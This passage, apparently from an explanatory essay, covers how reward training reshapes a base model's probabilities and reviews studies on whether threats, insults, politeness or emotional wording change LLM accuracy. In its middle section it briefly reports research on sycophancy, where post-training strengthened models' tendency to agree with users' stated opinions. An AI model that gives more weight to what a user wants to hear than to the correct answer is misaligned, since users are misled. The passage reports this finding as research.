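The test should measure refusals and accuracy separately, since the pattern might explain one and not the other. It also needs a model that reacts to threats, and a small model may not, so the test would take a lot of computing. Each of the 6.9-billion-weight models that Tice and colleagues trained took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so training three versions three times each would take about 180,000 hours. Retraining from a saved checkpoint would take much less, but the model would already have learned from the threats in the earlier training text.

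## What further training does to the distribution

A base model's probabilities estimate how a text would continue. After training with reward, an answer is probable if it was a likely continuation and also the kind that earned a high score. A threat that makes a base model's reply much worse may therefore have almost no effect on the assistant built from it, or a larger effect than it had on the base model.

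### Reward with a penalty for change

To train with reward, developers draw answers from the model, score them and adjust the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The scores may come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. If training only maximises the score, the best solution is to put all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) calls this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the scores matched human preferences perfectly. Milder forms, such as repetitive text, have appeared in translation, summarisation and story generation.

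The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt $x$, let $P_0(y \mid x)$ be the starting model's probability of an answer $y$, $P(y \mid x)$ the trained model's probability and $r(x, y)$ the reward. Rege gives the standard objective, which for a single prompt is

$$J(P) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(x, y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model. To find the best $P$, define a new distribution

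$$P^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, P_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{P^*(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

If we put this into the objective, the terms with $P_0$ cancel:

$$J(P) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, P^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $P$, and the divergence is smallest when the two distributions are equal, so the best choice is $P = P^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a similar short proof.

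Ideal training thus multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the log-odds change by the difference in reward divided by $\beta$:

$$\log\frac{P^*(a \mid x)}{P^*(b \mid x)} = \log\frac{P_0(a \mid x)}{P_0(b \mid x)} + \frac{r(x, a) - r(x, b)}{\beta}$$

### Reward as evidence

This equation has the same form as Bayes' rule in log-odds, where the prior and the evidence are added together. Korbak and colleagues therefore interpret the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

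In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model's distribution is the starting model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive. Suppose the starting model gives two replies equal probability, and their chances of being inoffensive are 90 per cent and 30 per cent. The trained model gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. With $\beta = 0.5$, the chances of being inoffensive are squared before weighting the replies, and the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1.

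When a rule is absolute, such as a ban on swear words, the target is the starting model's distribution with the forbidden texts removed and the probabilities of all the others scaled up in proportion. Drawing answers from the starting model and discarding every one that breaks the rule would give the same distribution.

The theorem describes the best possible distribution, which a training run may not reach. Korbak and colleagues note that the network may be unable to express that distribution. They also warn that a reward model is an imperfect substitute for what people want, and that training can exploit its mistakes. In two studies they cite, the people who compared answers agreed with each other only 68 and 72 per cent of the time.

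The penalty may matter less than the theory implies. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) observes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early, and some developers omit the penalty when they train models to reason. The formula is therefore an idealisation, like the mixture formula for prompts.

### A threat before and after training

Suppose a base model assigns a calm, correct reply a probability of 0.8, and a threat lowers this to 0.4. Suppose the calm reply earns 1 more unit of reward than any alternative, and $\beta$ is 0.25. Training then multiplies the odds of the calm reply by $e^{4}$, or about 54.6. The odds rise from 4 to about 218 without the threat, and from 0.67 to about 36 with it.

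| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the calm reply without the threat | 0.800 | 0.995 |
| Probability of the calm reply with the threat | 0.400 | 0.973 |
| Fall in probability due to the threat | 40 points | 2.2 points |
| Fall in log-odds due to the threat | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The threat shifts the log-odds by the same amount as before, but it now barely changes the probability, because the probabilities with and without the threat are both near the flat top of the S-shaped curve. The threat raises the number of bad replies from about 5 to 27 per thousand. A user who tried it ten times would probably not notice the difference, though a company with millions of users might.

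The example assumes that the reward gap between the calm reply and the others is the same for both prompts. The formula doesn't require this, because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. In the next table, the gap stays at 1 for the prompt without the threat, where the calm reply has a probability of 0.995, and varies for the prompt with the threat.

| Reward gap with the threat | Probability of the calm reply with the threat |
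|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.197 |
| 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 0.831 |
| 1 | 0.973 |
| 1.5 | 0.996 |

The gap could be zero if the reward model had never seen threats and scored all replies to them alike. It could be negative if the people who compared answers preferred a grovelling apology when the user was angry. If those people cared more than usual about calm replies to hostile users, the gap would be larger with the threat than without it, and the threat could even make a calm reply slightly more likely.

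Researchers who have both models can check the assumption by running the formula backwards. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, study the quantity

$$\beta \log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P_0(y \mid x)}$$

which acts as an implicit reward for the answer $y$. If post-training shifts the log-odds of a calm reply by the same amount with and without a threat, the gap is the same for both prompts. The value of $\beta$ doesn't affect this comparison. However, Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards depend heavily on the exact tokens. Training that raises the reward of one answer can leave a paraphrase unchanged or even lower its reward, so a fair test would have to add up the probabilities of many wordings of the calm reply.

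### Base models and assistants compared

Apparently nobody has published this comparison for threats. The closest work is on expressions of distress and on pressure from a user's opinion, and in both cases post-training made an effect stronger.

*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-27B, Qwen-32B and OLMo-32B. Base models aren't trained to answer chat messages, so the researchers gave every model the opening of a reply and had it write 50 continuations. Some openings ended after 20 tokens, to test whether the model would introduce negative emotion from a neutral start. Others ended at the first emotional expression, to test whether the model would continue in the same way. The researchers concluded that post-training amplifies distress in Gemma.

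In the worked example, training hides most of the base model's reaction. In Gemma, training had the opposite effect, so we can't assume that an assistant is steadier than its base model. The Gemma study measured emotional expression in the continuations rather than accuracy, but the same method would work for replies to threats.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that the attention heads responsible for agreeing with users' stated opinions were already active in the base model. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early heads, from 0.051 to 0.116 on a normalised scale of logit differences, while retrieval of the answer itself was essentially unchanged. An assistant can therefore find the right answer as well as its base model does, yet give more weight to what the user wants to hear. A threat that also states a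 wrong answer, such as "admit that it's 12 or I'll delete you", might exploit this tendency.

### Does reward training add abilities?

Training that only multiplies probabilities cannot raise an answer's probability from zero. This has led to a dispute over reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer to a mathematics or coding problem. Some researchers think this method teaches models to solve new problems. Others think it sharpens the distribution, so that the model more often gives good answers that the base model already gave occasionally.

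The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the chance to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to 0.01 per cent on the other. Average pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, rises from 2 to 45 per cent, while pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, falls from 99 to 51 per cent. The trained model is much more useful to someone who asks once, but it tends to solve fewer of the problems when given many attempts.

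Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it before and after.

| Problems | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@256 before | pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 9.9% | 42.5% | 67.2% | 64.3% |
| New, from the same collection | 10.2% | 28.3% | 69.1% | 63.9% |
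| MATH500, a standard test | 34.5% | 76.3% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

They also compared a similar pair of models on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. In repeated attempts, the base model solved 23 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23. The base model's successes don't seem to be lucky guesses. The researchers read its solutions to 25 hard problems from another test and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

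Yue and colleagues ran their main experiments without a penalty for moving away from the starting model. When they added a small one, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 was much lower, although in theory the penalty should preserve variety.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) later reports a similar pattern in a small test on Qwen3-14B, where training raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers an explanation that applies the exponential formula to solution strategies shared by many problems. Reward moves probability towards the strategies that work most often, but the hardest problems, which dominate pass@k when $k$ is large, may need other strategies.

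If training only sharpens a distribution, sharpening it by other means should work as well. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this without any training by sampling whole answers with probability proportional to $P_0(y \mid x)^4$. Their procedure repeatedly rewrites part of an answer and tends to keep the more probable version. The reward formula gives this same distribution when the reward is the base model's own log-probability and $\beta = 1/3$, so the method uses no outside information about which answers are correct.

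| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Sharpened whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

The base model could therefore achieve most of the gain in mathematics, though this required generating about nine times as many tokens. Low temperature does less well because it sharpens the distribution for each token separately, without accounting for what is likely to follow.

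*A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that faithful sharpening helps only if the base model is already fairly good at the task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) finds that sharpening Qwen3-4B-Base did not consistently reproduce the gain from reward training on AIME problems. It also finds that the trained model's answers were much less varied, with an average of 3.2 distinct openings in sixteen answers, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

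### Evidence for new abilities

The best evidence on the other side comes from problems that a model never solves before further training. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, adapted an old Flash game about sorting robots into a programming task with a new syntax. Qwen3-4B solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. After training, it solved all of them.

Ordinary reward training had failed on this task. The standard algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same problem, so it gets no training signal when every answer fails. Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply.

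Even with no successes in 12,800 attempts, the average chance of success could have been about 1 in 4,000. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so in principle the base model's distribution already includes every possible answer. But a model that goes from practically never solving a kind of problem to always solving it has gained an ability in any ordinary sense, even if we can describe the change as reweighting.

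The trained models could handle harder problems of the same type and some new combinations of skills, but did badly when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, where accuracy stayed near zero in most settings that required a new strategy.

There is also some evidence that training models to use tools gives them new abilities. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool and gave it 64 attempts at each of 300 problems. It solved 251, compared with 243 for the starting model. The trained model gained 13 problems and lost 5, so chance could account for part of the difference. Both models solved 84 of the 100 mathematics problems, which involved no searching. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger effect in another search agent, whose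 best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in sixteen.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) could test both views in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* because they controlled all their models' training data. They pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reward training improved pass@1 on problems of that length but never pass@128. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 per cent. Training on problems that were much too hard did not reliably raise it.

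So the two sides were often studying different problems. Standard mathematics tests resemble much of the pretraining text, so further training on such problems mostly sharpens the distribution the model already has. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes many of the conflicting findings to how well the base model already fits the task.

A teacher's solutions can also extend the range of problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of what each model could solve. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while plain reward training lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions added new information, so this result doesn't show what reward can do alone.

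The sharpening results matter for threats, even if sharpening isn't all that training does. People who threaten a model hope to get its best work more often, and reward training is already meant to do that. On the new problems in the study by Yue and colleagues, the gap between one attempt and 256 attempts was 59 points before training and 36 points afterwards. This gap is a rough guide to how much a better prompt could gain by bringing out ability the model already has, so the trained model still has room for improvement, but less than before.

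### Is it still a next-token predictor?

The common claim that a language model "only predicts the next word" can refer to the form of its output, what training rewards, or what the network computes, and it isn't equally true of all three.

As a description of the output, it is accurate, since an assistant still writes one token at a time.

As a description of training, it fits base models, which learn by minimising cross-entropy on each token. Reward training scores whole answers. In the ideal case, the trained model's next-token probabilities are

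$$P^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = P_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\frac{V(x, y_{\le t})}{V(x, y_{<t})}$$

where $V$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the starting model might finish the answer from that point. This follows from adding up $P^*$ over every answer that begins with the same tokens. A token becomes more probable if it tends to lead to a better ending.

Suppose a model can open an answer with either a quick guess or careful working. The starting model guesses 90 per cent of the time and works carefully the other 10 per cent. Guesses are right 10 per cent of the time, and careful working is right 90 per cent of the time. If a right answer earns 1 unit of reward and $\beta$ is 0.25, the ideal trained model chooses careful working 46 per cent of the time. It is no longer predicting what a typical document would contain. To give even the first token the right probability, the network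 has to compute something equivalent to a forecast of whether the answer will be right.

The phrase "predicts the next word" gives very little information about a model's internal computation. Even in pretraining, a transformer's computation at one token can help it predict much later ones, because later positions use the activations at earlier positions. When training reduces the loss on a later token, it also adjusts the earlier computation that contributed to that prediction.

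In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine tested how much this matters by training some models with these adjustments blocked, so that each position learned only from its own next token. On a synthetic task, ordinary training clearly led models to compute things early that were useful only later. The evidence was weaker on natural language, where most of what helped with later tokens also helped with the next one, though computing things purely for later use became more common in larger models.

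Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report a clearer case of planning in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Before the model had written any of that line, its activations contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

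These interventions show that the network had represented a likely ending several words ahead, and that this representation shaped the words in between. The rhyme alone is much weaker evidence, because the model might have found it only on reaching the last word. Claude 3.5 Haiku had been through post-training, so we can't tell from the experiment which stage of training produced the ability.

### What the description implies

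The best reason to call these models next-token predictors is that the description discourages unnecessary explanations. A threat reaches the network as a few extra tokens. If we can explain a frightened reply by the text the model learned from and the answers that earned reward, the reply alone gives us no reason to think the model is afraid. The description also predicts some odd mistakes, such as the errors in the cipher experiments when the right answer was improbable text. According to the sharpening results, even a large improvement in test scores may come mostly from answers the base model could already write.

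Predicting the next token does not in itself limit a model's ability. By the chain rule, any probability distribution over texts can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, including one that gives nearly all its probability to correct proofs. Good prediction can also require skill. If a text lists large numbers and then their prime factors, the only reliable way to predict the factors is to work them out. Reward training can go beyond human-written text, since a checker can reward a correct solution that no person has written.

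The chain rule doesn't guarantee that a particular network can do any of this. A network does only a fixed amount of computation per token, although it can write out intermediate steps and use them later. Whether training finds the necessary weights is an empirical matter.

By July 2025, training had made language models strong at mathematics. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's model solved five of that year's six problems within the contest's time limit, writing its proofs in ordinary language. The problems were new, so the model couldn't have copied the solutions from its training text.

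## Whether threats make answers more accurate

In May 2025, Sergey Brin said on the *All-In* podcast that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", for instance with physical violence. According to Windows Central's *I'm going to kidnap you*, he added that people in AI rarely discuss this because it feels weird, and that the traditional threat was to kidnap the model. He did not give figures or name any tasks.

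Few studies have compared the accuracy of answers with and without a threat. Many more have tested encouragement, insults and politeness, and the idea that emotional wording helps comes largely from those studies.

### Encouragement and discouragement

In *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues introduced EmotionPrompt, a method that adds one of 11 sentences, such as "This is very important to my career" or "You'd better be sure", to the end of an ordinary prompt. They tested it with six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on 24 simple tasks and 21 harder ones from a collection called BIG-Bench. They reported relative improvements of 8 per cent on the simple tasks and 115 per cent on BIG-Bench.

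Both figures come from choosing the best sentence for each task after seeing the results. The table gives scores for prompts written by people, averaged over the six models. On BIG-Bench, random guessing scores 0 and a human expert scores 100.

| Tasks | Original prompt | Average of the 11 sentences | Best sentence for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
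| Simple, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, no worked examples | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |

The 8 per cent figure is the average of four gains from the best sentence, two of them with prompts written by a program. The 115 per cent figure is the average of a 17 per cent gain with the human prompts and a 213 per cent gain with the program's prompts, whose starting score was only 2.39. On the simple tasks, a user who picked one of the sentences at random could expect to gain about a third of a point without examples and about two points with examples.

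The best of 11 sentences will usually beat the original prompt even if none of them affects accuracy. Suppose that scores on a task vary by chance from one wording to another, with a standard deviation of 2.25 points. The highest of 11 such scores is on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing it adds about 3.6 points, which is the whole gain in the first row of the table.

Some of the effect may still be real. With worked examples in the prompt, all six models averaged higher across the 11 sentences than their original scores. Without examples, three models improved and three got worse, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

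Li and colleagues also gave three models 817 questions that tend to attract false answers. With "You'd better be sure" in the prompt, the share of truthful answers from Vicuna, an open model, rose from 77 to 99 per cent, while the share of informative answers fell from 32 per cent to zero. A reply such as "I don't know" counts as truthful on this test, so a model can score higher for truthfulness without getting more questions right.

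In *NegativePrompt* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues tried ten sentences of the opposite kind, such as "Perhaps this task is just beyond your skill set", on the same 45 tasks. They reported gains of 12.89 and 46.25 per cent, again using the best sentence for each task. Averaged over all ten sentences, the score on the simple tasks fell from 56.08 to 54.37 without examples and rose from 59.47 to 64.15 with them. The BIG-Bench score rose from 14.31 to 14.96.

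Encouragement and discouragement thus both raised average scores little or not at all without examples, and more with them. This suggests that the emotional meaning of the sentences wasn't what mattered. The two studies' baseline scores also differed. With the original prompts and five examples, Llama 2 scored 5.08 on the simple tasks in the first study and 59.39 in the second. This 54-point gap is far larger than any effect of emotion in either study, and might be due to a different model size or different settings.

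### Politeness and insults

In *Should We Respect LLMs?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese, and had native speakers rank them. For English, they used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at five of the eight levels, where 8 is the politest.

| Politeness | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 70B, chat version | Llama 2 70B, base model |
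|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0 | 75.8 | 55.1 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 57.9 | 79.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| 3 | 59.4 | 73.9 | 49.0 | 53.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 76.6 | 51.3 | 54.1 |
| 1 | 51.9 | 76.5 | 28.4 | 51.2 |

GPT-3.5 scored about 5 points lower with the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag, than with the next rudest, and the chat version of Llama 2 scored about 23 points lower. GPT-4 did slightly better with the rudest prompt than with the politest. Its scores differed most between two adjacent politeness levels, 3 and 4, so other differences in wording probably affected them more than politeness did.

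Llama 2's score of 28.4 is close to the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on questions with four options. The model may still have been able to answer correctly. Yin and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right letter appeared anywhere in the reply, so a refusal that contained no letter counted as an error. In a separate test of social bias, this model refused many questions when the prompt was rudest.

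The base model, which was not trained to refuse, lost only 3 points between levels 2 and 1. Yin and colleagues adjusted the prompts slightly for this comparison, but the difference is large. Post-training made the reaction to insults stronger, as it did with distress and agreement with the user. If the same holds for threats, a fall in an assistant's accuracy may have little to do with how people in the pretraining text responded to threats.

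The pattern also varied between languages. In Japanese, GPT-3.5 got its best score at level 2 and its worst at level 1. In Chinese, it did poorly at both ends of the scale. ChatGLM3, a model trained mainly on Chinese, did better with the rudest prompt than with the three levels above it. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) also found that the effects of politeness depend on the language and the model, though it rated qualities such as clarity and depth rather than correctness.

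### A direct test of Brin's claim

The most direct test came three months after Brin's remark. In *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini on 198 very hard science questions from GPQA Diamond and 100 ten-option engineering questions from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times with each prompt, at a temperature of 1.

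The researchers compared a plain prompt with eight added wordings. Three were short threats, one each to kick a puppy, punch the model or report it to HR if the answer was wrong. A fourth was an email between two people saying the model would be shut down and replaced unless it answered correctly in all of 100 trials. Two promised a tip, one of a thousand dollars and the other of a trillion, and another was the sentence about the user's career. The last told the model that it was an expert who needed money for its mother's cancer treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that good work would earn a billion dollars.

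Each test compared eight wordings with the plain prompt on five models, making 40 comparisons. Five differences were statistically significant on GPQA Diamond and ten on MMLU-Pro. If the threshold was the usual 5 per cent, with no correction for the number of comparisons, about two in each test would be significant by chance. So the wordings probably had some real effects, but mostly on the two Gemini models, which accounted for 14 of the 15 significant differences. The other was on o4-mini, and there were none on GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini.

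Most of the effects were small. One of the clearer ones on GPQA Diamond was for Gemini 2.0 Flash with the sentence about the user's career, which isn't a threat. The difference was 4 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 6.5 points. With an interval that wide, the test could easily miss an effect of one or two points, but it would probably have detected a gain large enough for users to notice.

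The shutdown email sharply lowered both Gemini models' scores on MMLU-Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond. The researchers read the replies and found that the models were responding to the email instead of answering the question. This fits the idea that a prompt is evidence about its source, because an email is usually followed by a reply. The threat itself may have had no effect.

The story about the mother's cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 points. It was the only notable improvement in the study, and Meincke and colleagues regard it as a quirk of that model. The story combines a role, a reward, a death and a hint to check one's work, so we can't tell which of them helped. If the hint made the model work through the problem more carefully, a plain instruction to do so might have worked as well.

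Meincke and colleagues concluded that threats and tips have no meaningful effect on overall performance. The evidence is good for these five models and these questions, but it covers only short, rather comical threats on multiple-choice questions, mostly with small, cheap models. Brin used the word "historically", so he may also have been thinking of earlier models.

### Large swings on single questions

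Although the averages hardly changed, Meincke and colleagues reported that some wordings greatly changed the results on individual questions. The largest improvement was 36 percentage points, on GPQA Diamond, and the largest fall was 35 points, on MMLU-Pro. They concluded that a wording can raise or lower accuracy on a particular question, but that nobody can tell in advance which.

Swings of this size can arise by chance. Suppose that a model has a 50 per cent chance of getting a certain question right, with or without a threat. With 25 runs for each prompt, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is

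$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 points. A gap of 36 points, which is 9 runs out of 25, is about two and a half standard errors. That is unusual for any one question, but the test had 198 of them. The table shows how many gaps in either direction we would expect for one model and one wording if every question had even odds and the wording did nothing.

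| Size of gap | Chance for one question | Expected number among 198 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points or more | 20% | 40 |
| 28 points or more | 6.5% | 13 |
| 36 points or more | 1.5% | 3 |
| 44 points or more | 0.3% | 0.5 |

A model gets some real questions right almost every time and others almost never, and scores on those questions vary much less between runs. But the study had 40 combinations of model and wording. Even if only 50 of the 198 questions had close to even odds of a right answer for each model, chance would produce about 30 gaps of 36 points or more across all the combinations.

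In their summary of the study, the researchers call the changes on individual questions significant, but they don't explain how they tested them or whether they corrected for the number of questions. With a standard correction for 198 questions, a question the model gets right about half the time would need a gap of about 52 percentage points. By that standard, neither of the largest swings would count as evidence that the wording had any effect.

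Some of the swings could still be real effects of wording. A small shift in log-odds changes a probability most when it starts near 50 per cent, and Hua and colleagues found that harmless changes of template altered many verdicts on GPQA Diamond. Chance and a real effect of wording would therefore both produce the largest swings on questions where the probability is near 50 per cent.

To separate real effects from luck, researchers could rerun the questions with the largest swings. Real effects would reappear, while gaps due to luck would mostly shrink towards zero. For each undecided question, researchers would need about 400 runs with each prompt to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of 10 points.

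### Very polite and very rude prompts

Two months later, another study seemed to support Brin. For *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) had ChatGPT write 50 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and history, then put a polite or rude phrase before each one. A very polite version began with words like "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" A very rude one began with words like "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered each version ten times, giving only the letter of its answer.

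Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8 per cent for very polite prompts to 82.2 for neutral and 84.8 for very rude ones. The gap between the extremes is 4 points, or two questions out of 50. If rudeness corrected two answers and spoiled none, that would be weak evidence, since two coin flips land the same way half the time.

Dobariya and Kumar nevertheless reported very small p-values, because they treated the ten runs as their sample. GPT-4o gave nearly the same answers in every run, so the scores for each tone varied little and even a small gap looked reliable. Their test shows that the gap would probably reappear if someone gave the same 50 questions to the same model, but not that rudeness would help on other questions a user might ask.

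Even the first of these didn't hold when the same researchers tested GPT-4o on the 50 questions again in February 2026. The model scored 82.2 per cent with very polite prompts and 82.6 per cent with very rude ones. Neutral prompts now did worst, at 80.4 per cent.

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of opening phrases and the same instruction to reply with a letter, but with 1,446 questions on anatomy, astronomy, biology, American history, philosophy and law. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. For each model and subject, they compared very rude prompts separately with neutral and very polite ones. Very rude prompts did worse in 27 of the 36 comparisons, better in 5 and equally well in 4.

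The 36 comparisons overlap, because each set of very rude answers counts twice. In the 18 comparisons with neutral prompts, very rude prompts did worse in 12, better in 2 and equally well in 4. If rudeness made no difference and the comparisons were independent, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1 per cent of the time. They aren't fully independent, since all three models answered the same questions, but the result suggests that rudeness slightly reduces accuracy.

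The harm was small in every case. Only 3 of the 36 differences were significant, all in philosophy or law and none for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The largest was 3.2 points. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two significant results among 36.

### Threats on 570 questions

In a larger study, *Mind Your Tone* (2026), Dobariya and Kumar added flattery and threats to their five tones. The threats included "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." They used ten MMLU questions from each of 57 subjects and ran every version ten times. The table shows the accuracy of four models with five of the seven tones.

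| Model | Neutral | Very polite | Very rude | Flattering | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 81.0% | 81.2% | 80.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 70.9% | 72.6% | 67.0% | 60.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5-nano | 82.4% | 80.3% | 78.0% | 78.1% | 71.2% |

Threats lowered the accuracy of three models by 2, 7 and 11 percentage points and raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 1.3 points, or between seven and eight questions out of 570. That gain is the best published support for Brin's claim from a direct test of threats.

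Even that gain doesn't seem to come entirely from the threat. Every tone that Dobariya and Kumar added, including politeness and flattery, made Gemini 2.5 Flash a little more accurate. The other five tones raised its accuracy by 0.6 points on average, and the threat raised it by only about 0.7 points more than that, a difference of four questions.

The significance test for this gain again treats the ten runs as the sample. A test over questions would depend on how many answers the threat corrected and how many it spoiled. The net gain of seven or eight questions would reach about two standard errors only if about 14 or fewer answers changed in total. Dobariya and Kumar found that tone moved accuracy by 18 to 23 points in the most sensitive subjects, such as law and formal logic, so the number of changes may well be higher.

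The fall on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite has better support. That model gave practically identical answers in every run, so the researchers had to compare its answers question by question, and the 6.7-point fall was still highly significant. The fall on GPT-5-nano is much larger than the average loss of about 3 points from the other five tones, so extra words alone probably don't explain it.

These drops in accuracy don't necessarily mean that the models reasoned worse. The researchers' program compared the letter in each reply with the right answer, so a refusal would presumably count as a mistake, as it did for Llama 2. Some of the threats were also insults, including one that called the model "the worst of all scumbags", and we can't tell from the results whether the insult or the threat lowered accuracy.

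Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone may determine how a model allocates its effort. A threat could lead to longer reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash and trigger safety checks in GPT-5-nano. They describe this as speculation, and their accuracy scores can't test it. Counting refusals and measuring the length of the models' reasoning with each tone would help.

The result for GPT-4o may also depend on the set-up. In *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o answered 570 questions with flattering, rude and threatening prompts and scored between 88.6 and 89.0 per cent with each.

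### Fear and anger in the prompt

A user can also express emotion without threatening anyone. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a short sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests. One of the fearful sentences was "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" In most cases accuracy changed little, and the same emotion could raise one model's accuracy and lower another's.

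The table shows the results for fear and anger on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column gives the results when the researchers also reworded the problem itself.

| Model | No emotion | Fear | Anger | Fear, with the problem reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 95.0% | 95.1% | 94.8% | 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS | 94.7% | 93.3% | 92.9% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 95.0% | 94.7% | 94.6% | 92.1% |
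| Qwen3 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 89.8% |

Rewording the problem lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, more than adding fear or anger did for any of the four models. It made little difference whether the emotional sentence came before, inside or after the problem.

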